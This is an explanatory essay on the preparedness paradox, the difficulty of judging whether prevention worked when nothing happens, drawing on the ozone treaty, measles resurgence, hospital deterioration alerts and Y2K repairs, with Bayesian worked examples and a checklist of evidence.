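# The preparedness paradox: judging prevention when nothing happens

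## What is the preparedness paradox, and what can a quiet outcome prove?

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation limits the harm a danger does, and people then take the small harm as proof that the preparation was unnecessary. The ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, is an example. In the 1980s scientists warned that industrial chemicals were thinning it and that more skin cancer would follow. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut the chemicals, and the predicted disaster did not come. Decades later, a critic of economist Alex Tabarrok's paper on preparing for pandemics cited the ozone warnings as an example of exaggeration. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), Tabarrok replies that the treaty is one of the reasons the disaster never happened.

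Many people share the critic's view. In July 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh asked his Twitter followers whether they remembered the years of panic over the ozone hole, and how everyone then "suddenly just stopped talking about it". He grouped acid rain with it. LADbible reported tens of thousands of likes, retweets and replies. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"* reviewed online comments about British councils that had dropped their climate emergency declarations, and repeatedly found climate change described as the latest in a long line of hoaxes. Walsh points only to an absence of talk, which is weak evidence because topics leave the news for many reasons. Scientific American's *Whatever happened to the ozone hole, acid rain and DDT?* observes that each decade's signature environmental crisis seems to fade away, leaving people wondering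 whether anyone solved it.

The definition, however, assumes that the preparation worked and that people failed to notice. Invoking the preparedness paradox therefore cannot settle a dispute about whether preparation worked in a particular scare. A false alarm (a warning of a danger that would not have caused the predicted harm even if nobody had acted) is followed by the same uneventful years. A quiet outcome is the neutral term for a period in which a predicted disaster does not occur, whatever the reason.

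### An old phrase with a newer meaning

The phrase "preparedness paradox" goes back to at least 1949 and has had other meanings that don't involve a disaster that did not happen. In US congressional hearings that year, General Omar Bradley used it for a budget dilemma facing military planners, in which paying for readiness could bankrupt the country but the Army could not do its job without the expense. Aino Ruggiero and Marita Vos used it in 2014 for a difficulty in planning for terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, where the authorities need the public to act but doubt that it can. The consultancy Roland Berger used it in 2017 for aerospace and defence executives who felt ready for geopolitical shocks, which they could not influence, but unready for changes in technology, which they could.

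The term's present sense spread with COVID-19. In March 2020 the blog kottke.org collected several versions of the idea under the title *The Paradox of Preparation* (2020). The broadcaster Chris Hayes, who got the phrase from a doctor, said the only way to get ahead of an epidemic is to do things that seem like overreactions at the time, as when Japan closed its schools for a month with very few confirmed cases. James Hamblin, a doctor and journalist, worried that if shutdowns worked perfectly, people would look back on them as totally unnecessary. By 2022 Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, was using "preparedness paradox" for the general pattern in an NPR interview, *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). Her best example was Y2K, the worldwide effort to repair computers that might have misread the year 2000.

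In Germany, the virologist Christian Drosten called the same complaint the "prevention paradox" in an April 2020 interview carried by the health news site CodeBlue. Germans saw that their hospitals were coping and could not understand why their shops had to shut, because they were looking at their own surroundings rather than at New York or Spain.

In *Mechanics of pandemics*, Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) still use Drosten's name for the paradox and explain why personal experience misleads people. If a disease sends a large share of the infected to intensive care, hospitals fill up while infections are still rare. Protecting hospitals therefore means keeping infections so rare that hardly anybody knows a patient. By contrast, everybody knows someone with a cold, because nobody tries to suppress colds. When control succeeds, the more dangerous the disease, the fewer sick acquaintances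 a person has. Contreras and colleagues call the lack of sick acquaintances a strong indicator of successful control. That seems too strong, because people would also have no sick acquaintances if the disease had never been much of a threat. Inferring successful control requires separate evidence that the disease is severe and would otherwise be spreading.

### Rose's paradox and Merton's prophecy

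Drosten's name for the problem causes confusion because epidemiologists were already using it for something different. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the name "prevention paradox" to the fact that a measure can bring large benefits to a population but offer very little to each person who takes part. Rose often cited figures on Down's syndrome, which affected about 0.7 per 1,000 births to mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 births to mothers aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, and so they had 51% of the babies with the syndrome, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13%. A programme aimed at the people at highest risk would miss most cases, while a programme aimed at everybody, as with seat belts, involves many people who would have been fine without it.

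*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* still uses the term in Rose's sense, and notes that public support for such measures may be weak because participants get so little out of them. Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew exactly how many lives seat belts save each year, because the benefit to any one driver on any one trip would still be tiny. The preparedness paradox, by contrast, arises because people cannot see whether there was any benefit at all.

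In practice the two overlap. Rose remarked that preventive medicine has few grateful patients because its successes are non-events. *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (Fineberg, 2013) lists obstacles to prevention, starting with the invisibility of success. Others include the weak emotional pull of "statistical lives" and the fact that the benefits often go to someone other than the payer.

The other neighbouring idea comes from sociology. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Robert Merton (1948) told a parable set in 1932, in which a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank and makes the rumour true. Merton discussed the reverse case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes what people do. It is now usually called the self-defeating prophecy. The philosopher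 Maarten Boudry, in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* (2020), applied the idea to the epidemiologists of that spring. He wrote that any prophet of doom with a conscience hopes to be wrong and works hard to make the prediction fail.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that people believe and act on, and so prevent what it predicted. The preparedness paradox is the mistake of looking only at the quiet outcome and concluding that the preparation was unnecessary. Either can occur without the other. Engineers who quietly maintain a dam have made no public prophecy, but people may still tell them that the dam has never had a problem and that the maintenance budget is too big. A forecast of heavy traffic can defeat itself by sending drivers onto other roads, but if the drivers understand why the road is clear, nobody has made a mistake.

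Merton noticed that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof of having been right. When a prophecy defeats itself, the sceptic can cite events in the same way. A forecaster can partly guard against this by predicting what will happen if nobody acts, although such a forecast is awkward to score. Merton also thought that these prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. But a forecast of an asteroid strike could defeat itself if someone had the means to deflect the asteroid.

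### Four outcomes, two of them quiet

Either people act on a warning or they do not, and either the disaster comes or it does not. That gives four combinations.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **People acted** | The danger was real. The action failed, or only reduced the harm. | Quiet outcome. The action worked, or no disaster was coming. |
| **Nobody acted** | The danger was real, and people ignored the warning or never heard it. | Quiet outcome. The danger was unreal, or people were lucky. |

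The city is intact in both outcomes in the right-hand column, so afterwards they can be distinguished only by the receipts for the preparation. Within the top right cell, it is harder to tell whether the programme saved the city, because the receipts and the intact city would look the same if there had been no threat.

The left-hand column is easier to interpret, and this has a perverse effect. A reader commenting on *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complained that early action seems useful only when it merely softens a disaster, "that is, when it is not all that successful". Kayyem's interview gives an example. The 2011 tsunami struck two Japanese nuclear plants, Fukushima and Onagawa. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and was hit harder, but it did not melt down because its staff had prepared to shut it down safely. Since the tsunami did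 strike, it would be hard to call Onagawa's precautions an overreaction.

She also describes an earthquake some years after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Officials did not know whether another wave was coming, so they sounded the alarms, and people ran to the hills. No tsunami arrived. Kayyem counts this as a success because it showed that the warning system worked. This quiet outcome is also easy to interpret, which is rare. Running uphill cannot stop a wave, so the evacuation cannot be the reason none came. When a preparation only shields people from a hazard, everyone can still see whether the hazard occurred. That evidence is missing when the preparation acts on the hazard itself, as the Montreal Protocol did with the chemicals and as school closures do with a virus.

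### The comparison nobody can observe

Nobody can observe the counterfactual that would settle these arguments, which is what would have happened without the preventive action. For example, because countries signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody can count the skin cancers that would have occurred without it. People have to use indirect evidence instead, such as a computer model or a comparison with a country that did less.

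Boudry argues that a critic of Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown should weigh it against the number of people who would have died without it, not the actual death toll. Using a model, researchers at Imperial College London had estimated about half a million deaths if the virus spread unchecked. Boudry grants that the model may have been wrong, through a faulty assumption or some other error. So a low death toll after a lockdown neither refutes nor confirms the estimate.

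Later events sometimes provide something close to a counterfactual. Milman (2025), in *US could see return of acid rain due to Trump's rollbacks*, reports that Gene Likens, whose experiments helped to identify acid rain in North America in the 1960s, warned that the Trump administration's cuts to pollution rules could help to bring it back. If the rules were removed and acid rain returned, that would be strong evidence that the rules had been preventing it. But the evidence would come from the power stations and cars of the 2020s, and someone would still have to argue that the same would have happened in the 1990s without the rules.

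Much confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one: that the danger was real, that the action removed it, and that the action was worth its cost. Kayyem, for example, told NPR that the Y2K repair effort "was actually successful because nothing happened" when the date changed. This reverses the mistake of the sceptic who takes a quiet outcome as proof that there was no danger. The date change would also have passed quietly if the old software had posed little danger. She may be right about Y2K, but the quiet outcome doesn't prove it.

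The claims come apart easily. A danger can be real and the action useless, as when an outbreak dies out by chance while officials are handing out a remedy that does nothing. An action can remove a real danger and still be a bad bargain, if a tenth of the money would have done the job. It is easier to overlook that an action can be worth its cost even when the danger turns out to have been unreal. Fire insurance is a sensible purchase for a house that never burns down. Whether to act is a decision for the time when nobody knows the answer, and a rough test for it is that prevention is worth buying if

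*chance that the danger is real × cut in risk if it is real × size of the loss > cost of the action.*

Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real, and a measure would cut the risk of loss from 90% to 10% if it is. The measure is worth buying at any price up to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the loss. A quiet outcome does not change that calculation, but it may change what people should believe about the danger, by an amount that can be calculated.

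### How far a quiet outcome should move belief

This example uses the same numbers. The danger has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, disaster happens 90% of the time when nobody tries to prevent it and 10% of the time when somebody does. If it isn't real, disaster never happens.

In a hypothetical set of 200 such warnings, 100 are about real dangers and 100 about unreal ones, and people take preventive action every time. Ten of the real dangers end in disaster anyway. The other 90 pass quietly, as do all 100 of the unreal ones. The danger was therefore real in 90 of the 190 quiet cases, so a quiet outcome should lower belief in the danger only from 50% to about 47%.

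The general rule is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the belief beforehand and *r* is the risk of disaster from a real danger under the conditions that actually held, then

*belief after a quiet outcome = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].*

What matters is *r*, the risk that was still there while everyone was watching. The same count for other situations gives very different answers:

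| What happened | Real dangers still quiet, of 100 | Unreal dangers still quiet, of 100 | Belief that the danger was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prevention, quiet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Good prevention, quiet | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| No prevention, quiet | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Good prevention, quiet; then a similar untreated case, also quiet | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Good prevention, quiet; then a partly protected case, also quiet | 63 | 100 | 39% |

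A person who says "it was never a danger" after a thorough effort at prevention is reasoning as if the 9% row applied, when the right row is the one with 47%. If prevention is perfect, a quiet outcome carries no information about whether the danger was real, because the outcome would have been quiet either way. The table doesn't support people who say "we prevented it" either, because in every row a quiet outcome lowers the probability that the danger was real or leaves it unchanged. Anyone who wants to show that the danger existed needs other evidence.

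The arithmetic is also why these arguments go on for so long: two people can reason correctly from the same events and still disagree as much as before. After good prevention and a quiet outcome, someone who was 90% sure of the danger should still be 89% sure, and someone who gave it 10% should now give it 9%.

Suppose prevention never causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Then the 190 quiet cases include 80 in which prevention averted a disaster, 10 in which the danger was real but luck would have kept things quiet anyway, and 100 in which there was no danger. The chance that prevention made the difference in a given quiet case is therefore about 42% (80 of 190), which is substantial but far from enough to show that prevention worked.

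This assumes that people know how well the prevention works, but they usually argue about that too. Suppose there is an even chance that the measure is useless and leaves the risk at 90%. Of the 100 real dangers, 45 now stay quiet with a measure that works and 5 with one that does not. That makes 50 real dangers among 150 quiet cases, so belief that the danger was real falls to 33%. A sceptic who thinks the precautions were worthless can therefore treat the quiet outcome as stronger evidence against the danger than a sceptic who thinks they were thorough. But if the danger was real, the quiet outcome raises the chance that the measure worked from 50% to 90%.

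The last two rows of the table add an untreated comparison, which is a similar country, organisation, patient or AI model that did not receive the preventive measure. After the first quiet outcome there are 90 real dangers to every 100 unreal ones. If the untreated case faces the same danger, only one in ten of the real ones will leave it unharmed, so 9 remain, and belief that the danger was real drops from about 47% to about 8%. If disaster had struck the untreated case, belief would have risen to 100%, because in this example only real dangers cause disasters. Northern Italy was roughly this kind of comparison in the spring of 2020. It was about ten days ahead of the rest of Europe, Boudry writes, and what happened there did much to turn opinion against the people who had been calling the virus overblown.

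However, few comparison cases are truly untreated. A country that vaccinates nobody still gets some protection if all its neighbours vaccinate. Suppose this protection lowers the untreated case's risk from 90% to 30%. Then 63 of the 90 real dangers would leave it unharmed, and belief in the danger falls only to about 39%. Two careful people can look at the same quiet neighbour and reach 8% and 39% because they disagree about a factual question, how exposed the neighbour really was. They also have to agree that it faced the same danger and that its luck was independent of everyone else's.

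### Two civilisations and an asteroid

A clean record can also mislead when nobody has tried to prevent anything. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes two civilisations that face some yearly chance of an asteroid impact. Civilisation A spends heavily on finding and deflecting asteroids. From time to time it deflects one on a collision course, and it judges its strategy a success. Civilisation B spends nothing because it thinks the risk is too small to worry about, and it also judges its strategy a success as long as nothing hits. An impact would destroy Civilisation B, leaving nobody to revise that judgement.

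An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 civilisations like B each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal impact every year. After 500 years, about 606 survive and 394 have been destroyed. Every survivor can point to five centuries without a fatal impact and say that telescopes would have been a waste of money.

In the table above, a quiet outcome without prevention cut belief in the danger to 9%. That calculation assumed an observer who would be alive to see the disaster if it happened. The Bs would not have survived a disaster, so those who remain have a clean record whether the risk is large or small. How much they may infer from their own survival is disputed in anthropics, the study of how to reason from evidence that one must exist to see. The essay advises being highly sceptical of neglect as a strategy towards risks of extinction, since neglect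 looks better to survivors than it is.

The argument gives no reason to think that asteroids, or anything else, are especially dangerous. It also applies only where disaster removes the people who would have learned from it. A town that floods after neglecting its defences is still there to learn from the mistake. The two civilisations have both recorded zero impacts, but their evidence differs. B can point only to its survival, while A has a list of the asteroids it deflected and the orbits that would have ended in a collision, so an outsider could check the calculations.

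## How can anyone show that a disaster was averted?

Atmospheric chemists understood the damage to the ozone layer well enough to run a computer model of a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which ozone-depleting chemicals were still in use. Astronomers could similarly calculate the path a deflected asteroid would have taken if left alone.

### The world without the ozone treaty

The treaty covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and some related compounds. NOAA (2026), the US oceans and weather agency, explains the chemistry in its announcement on the 2026 ozone hole. Air currents carry the gases up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine atoms, which destroy ozone. The atoms survive the reaction, so each can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is worst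 over Antarctica in spring. A ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there. Clouds form in that air, and reactions on their particles convert chlorine into more destructive forms.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, and laboratory work and atmospheric measurements later confirmed it. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used this knowledge to simulate the "world avoided" with a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. The simulation assumed that nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and that their production grew by 3% a year.

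By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of the ozone it had in 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Severe depletion at the poles lasted all year instead of one season. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because stronger upward winds had cooled the air enough to start reactions like those in the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

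These projections combine well-tested chemistry with a guess that production would have grown 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years and increasing twelvefold in 85. Without a treaty, some firms might have found substitutes anyway, and governments would probably have acted once people were getting sunburned in half the usual time. The simulation shows what the assumed emissions would have done to the ozone layer, which is not quite the same as what would have happened if the 1987 negotiations had failed. The figure for 2020 is more reliable than the one for 2065, because the tropical collapse depends on conditions that nobody has observed in the tropics.

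Models of this kind can also be too optimistic, because they can only include the mechanisms their builders know about. The Antarctic ozone hole that British scientists reported in 1985 came as a surprise because earlier calculations had left out the reactions on cloud particles.

The ozone hole made the case for the treaty much easier to argue than most cases for prevention. It appeared before the treaty, so there was direct evidence of the danger. Modellers could also test their models against it. A model that could not reproduce the real hole would be hard to trust about what would have happened without the treaty. If governments had banned CFCs in 1974 and no hole had ever formed, the ban would have done more good but would be harder to defend today.

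The ozone hole has not gone away. In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging about 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. A year earlier it had been one of the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (WMO, 2026). Judging the treaty by either year alone would be misleading, because the difference was mostly weather. An unusually strong polar vortex in 2026 enlarged the area cold enough for rapid ozone loss. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. His estimate is a small-scale counterfactual, with the year's weather held fixed and only the chemicals changed.

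A breach of the treaty provided another check. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019, after the discovery had drawn wide attention, global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The episode is good evidence that the ban was holding emissions down and that monitors could detect violations. It was too short to show much about how emissions affect ozone loss.

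The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The delay could reach a decade when the effect of space debris is included, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

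WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the evidence on the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed in place. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Checking such forecasts takes decades of measurement, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

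### Measles after vaccination falls

It is harder to calculate how a disease would have spread, because that depends on who meets whom. But when protection lapses, people can see whether the danger comes back.

The United States eliminated measles in 2000. Elimination means that no chain of infection lasts 12 months or more inside the country. Travellers kept bringing the virus in, but the outbreaks they started died out.

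They have since become much larger. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which oversees elimination in the region, counted 280 US cases in the first 48 weeks of 2024 (PAHO, 2024). For the whole of 2025 it counted 2,242, with three deaths (PAHO, 2026). By 12 November 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had confirmed 5,412 cases for the year, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026) reports. That is the highest total since 1991. On 17 November the United States lost its elimination status, along with Mexico and Bolivia. Canada had lost its status a year earlier, after an outbreak that brought 5,436 cases in 2025.

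Vaccination rates had meanwhile fallen. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) reports 92.4% coverage among US kindergarten children. The target is 95% with two doses in every community, according to the PAHO director's remarks on Canada's loss of status (PAHO, 2025). Measles is so contagious that a shortfall of under three percentage points matters. Suppose that one infected person would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. If 95% of people are immune, that person infects an average of 15 × 0.05, or 0.75 others, and the outbreak shrinks. If 92.4% are immune, the average is 15 × 0.076, or 1.14, and the outbreak grows. Real populations do not mix this evenly. Unvaccinated families tend to live near one another, so an outbreak can grow in one town even when the national average looks high enough.

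The pattern of cases also points to vaccination. JUCM (2025), a journal of urgent care medicine, gives PAHO's figure that 89% of cases in the Americas in 2025 were in people who were unvaccinated or of unknown vaccination status. If 90 people in a population of 100 were vaccinated and cases were split the same way, the ten unvaccinated people would account for 89% of cases and the 90 vaccinated people for 11%, so the risk per person would be about 73 times higher without the vaccine. This overstates the vaccine's effect, because some people of unknown status had probably been vaccinated, and unvaccinated people are more likely to be exposed to the virus. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap that large.

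Several other things could have contributed to the resurgence. The most important is that more of the virus has been arriving from abroad. In an August risk assessment, PAHO (2026) counted 45,262 cases in the Americas in the first 28 weeks of the year, nearly six times as many as in the same weeks of 2025. Most of the 2025 outbreaks in the region began with an imported case, and Mexico Business News' *PAHO Urges Response After Americas Lose Measles-Free Status* (2025) lists increased mobility and falling vaccination as causes.

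Imports probably explain part of the rise in US measles cases. They don't explain the loss of elimination status well, because the country had been receiving imported cases for 25 years without a lasting outbreak. According to Inquisitr's *PAHO panel finds US lost measles elimination status, KFF Health News reports* (2026), PAHO's experts looked for a single strain that had spread continuously for 12 months, since that is a sign of local spread rather than repeated arrivals. More testing alone probably doesn't explain the rise either. More than 590 people went to hospital in 2026 and states reported ten deaths, and doctors would have noticed cases that severe in earlier years too.

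So the evidence that vaccination had been suppressing measles is strong. It is weaker on how many of the 5,412 people would have stayed well if coverage had not fallen, because nobody knows how many outbreaks the extra imported cases would have started anyway.

Withdrawing a preventive measure can produce a misleading calm. If a country stopped vaccinating, most of its people would still be immune, and it might have a quiet year or two while the number of unprotected children grew. A sceptic could cite those years as proof that the vaccine had been unnecessary. The opposite error is to blame the withdrawal for everything that goes wrong afterwards, when the weather, the economy or conditions in neighbouring countries may also have changed. Withdrawal also puts people at risk, so nobody would choose to collect evidence this way even for measles, and it is useless for studying dangers that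 can only strike once.

### Hospital alarms that look false because they worked

Hospitals face a version of the preparedness paradox. Many use software that estimates each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse and alerts staff when the risk is high. If an alert is correct and treatment prevents the decline, the hospital's records show an alert and a patient who didn't get worse, just as they would after a false alarm.

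In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. The software issues alerts for 16 of those 20 and misses the other four. It also issues alerts for four patients who would not deteriorate. In this example, treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations among the patients it reaches.

| | Alerts hidden from staff | Staff treat every alerted patient |
|---|---|---|
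| Alerted patients who deteriorate | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Total who deteriorate | 20 | 8 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 80% | 20% |
| Deteriorations that had an alert | 80% | 50% |

The share of alerts that appear correct has dropped from 80% to 20%, even though the software has not changed and 12 people have escaped harm. Sixteen alerts now look like false alarms. Four of them were, and the other 12 were for patients who would have deteriorated without treatment. If the treatment had worked every time, all 20 alerts would look false, and the only patients to deteriorate would be four whom the software had rated safe.

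Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in 2019 in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They wrote that the better a model and the treatment that follows it are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They also warned that the usual repair, refitting the model on newer data, may not be the best response. In the example, patients with those warning signs would deteriorate only 20% of the time in the new data. A refitted model might then stop issuing alerts for them, the staff would stop treating them, and the 12 deteriorations would return.

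The opposite can happen too, and it is worse for patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model to predict survival and offers radiotherapy only to patients predicted to live at least six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

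As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second are alive after six months. Under the new policy, the patients with fast-growing tumours get no radiotherapy and only 20 of them survive that long, while the other group still has 70 survivors. Twenty more people have died, and the model now distinguishes better between patients who will live and patients who will die.

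*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives an example of an error that reinforces itself. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors use a blood-oxygenating machine only for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it and dies. The death goes into the records as a correct prediction. When engineers retrain the model on those records, it predicts even lower chances of survival for similar patients.

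Hospitals often check a model's calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of getting worse do get worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to decide on treatment, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed the treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. If a well-calibrated model does change outcomes, some of its predicted risks will no longer match the actual rates.

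But poor accuracy is not in itself a good sign, because the supplier of a bad alarm could always say that its false alerts were for patients whom the staff had saved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the same drop in accuracy can mean benefit or harm, depending on what the hospital did before. If the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the high-risk patients, a drop suggests that the treatment is helping them. If it used to treat everybody and now leaves out the low-risk patients, a drop suggests that those patients are getting worse. The paper's proofs cover only a simple setting, in which the model adds one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one.

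Researchers can measure the harm averted by comparing what happens to patients with and without the alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of doctors or nurses to see the model's output or not. In wards like those in the example, 8 patients in every 100 would deteriorate with the alerts and 20 without them, so the alerts would prevent 12 deteriorations per 100 patients. The trial couldn't identify which 12 patients the alerts had helped, because the four real false alarms would look the same. It could also understate the benefit if staff learn good habits from the alerts and carry them over to the other wards.

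Sometimes a rule creates a comparison without a trial. At one US academic hospital, the software triggered an alert at a risk score of 65. A patient who scores 64 is much like one who scores 66, but only the second sets off an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients on either side of that line and found that the alerts led to significantly fewer escalations of care, such as emergency transfers to intensive care, but to no statistically significant fall in deaths. The result is encouraging, but it is less certain when the comparison includes patients further from the line, and it is weak evidence about patients with very high scores, who might gain most. The study also tested the software, the alert and a joint review by doctors and nurses as a package, so the same software might achieve nothing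 in a hospital where staff ignore it.

Another approach, which Lenert and colleagues favour, is to include treatment in the model, so that it makes a conditional forecast of what will happen to the patient with or without treatment. A forecast of "80% risk if untreated" remains correct after the patient is treated and recovers. But the 80% is hard to estimate. If doctors have treated every patient who looked that ill, there are no untreated patients to learn from, and the estimate has to come from old records or assumptions.

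### A checklist for averted harm

The same kinds of evidence can support "we prevented it" or "it was never a danger", so it is only fair to decide in advance what each side would expect to find. Some of this evidence is available in almost any dispute. One kind is a comparison with places that took few precautions, such as the countries that did little about Y2K. Another comes from deliberately withdrawing a precaution, as in an ablation, where researchers remove a safety measure from an AI system to see what changes.

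No single piece of evidence is conclusive, and several pieces with the same weakness provide less support than they seem to. For example, if ten models all assume 3% growth in CFCs, their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. The ozone case is persuasive because laboratory chemistry, the yearly ozone hole and the CFC-11 breach could each have contradicted the theory independently.

| Evidence | Supports "we prevented it" if | Supports "it was never a danger" if | How it can mislead |
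|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated comparison | Similar cases without the measure suffered | They were fine too | They had hidden protection, or faced a different danger |
| Faults found in tests | Inspectors found faults that would have caused serious failures | They found few faults, or only trivial ones | People who sell repairs may exaggerate what they find |
| Leaks through the defence | Harm appeared where the measure failed or did not reach | Gaps in the measure caused no harm | The leak may be too small or too brief to do damage |
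| More protection, less harm | Harm fell steadily as protection rose | Harm was the same at every level of protection | Well-protected places may be richer or safer anyway |
| Withdrawal | Harm returned when the measure lapsed | Harm stayed away for good | Protection can outlast the measure, or something else may have changed |
| Mechanism-based model | A model that fits past observations predicts serious harm without the measure | The same model predicts little harm | It may omit a mechanism, or guess wrongly how people would have behaved |

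## Did the Y2K repairs prevent a disaster?

The Y2K repairs left nearly every kind of evidence on that checklist. Engineers tested systems before the deadline and recorded what they found, some faults remained, and some countries did far less than others. Even so, two well-informed people, each with a reputation at stake, have reached opposite conclusions. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's Y2K work internationally, believes the repairs prevented a great deal of harm. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who published sceptical articles about Y2K in 1999, believes most of the spending achieved nothing.

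### Two-digit years and how to repair them

In the 1960s computers read data from punched cards with 80 columns, and storage was expensive, so programmers saved space by leaving the century out of dates. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, illustrates the fault with a program that works out the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it subtracts 50 from 99 and gets 49, but in 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. A program that made this error might carry on, pass the error to other systems or stop, and it was very hard to predict which.

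US standards published in 1968 and 1971 made the six-digit date official, though both allowed longer forms. The computer scientist Robert Bemer responded in 1971 with what Loeb identifies as the first published warning, a mild one advising "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 Bemer explained that programs might fail in 2000 because the year would be ambiguous. Few organisations acted until the 1990s. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, quotes Alan Greenspan, the head of the US Federal Reserve, who had written programs with two-digit years in the 1960s and was proud of the space he saved. Greenspan said it had never entered his mind that they would last more than a few years.

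Engineers also had several related faults to deal with. Many personal computers kept the century in a separate part of memory that did not update itself, and some restarted in the new year with their clocks at 1 April 1980. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others knew that century years are usually not leap years but had forgotten that 2000 was an exception.

The most thorough of the three main repairs Thomas describes was to expand every year to four digits in the programs, their stored files and every other system that exchanged data with them. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the two-digit years and added a rule for reading them. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would then correctly calculate that the person born in 1950 was 50 in 2000. But it would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015, and the rule would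 stop working in 2020, when the window ended. Connected systems also all had to use the same window.

The third option was to scrap the old system and buy a new one. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more. Buyers then asked for extra features, the projects ran late, and firms cut testing short to meet the fixed deadline.

### A bill that nobody can add up

The usual estimate of the worldwide cost is $300 billion to $500 billion, a range that Thomas gives but says is not well evidenced. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the upper figure to a Newsweek journalist. The research firm IDC put the total at $320 billion, with $134 billion of it in the United States. Gartner, another research firm, put the American share at $150 billion to $225 billion, while the Commerce Department put it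 at about $100 billion. Since estimates for the United States alone differ by more than a factor of two, nobody can know the world total precisely.

It is also unclear which spending should count as Y2K repair. A firm that replaced its accounting system in 1998 had dealt with Y2K, but it had also gained a newer system. The Commerce Department noted that some of the spending only brought forward purchases that firms would have made eventually. Other purchases were pointless. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers had to upgrade it.

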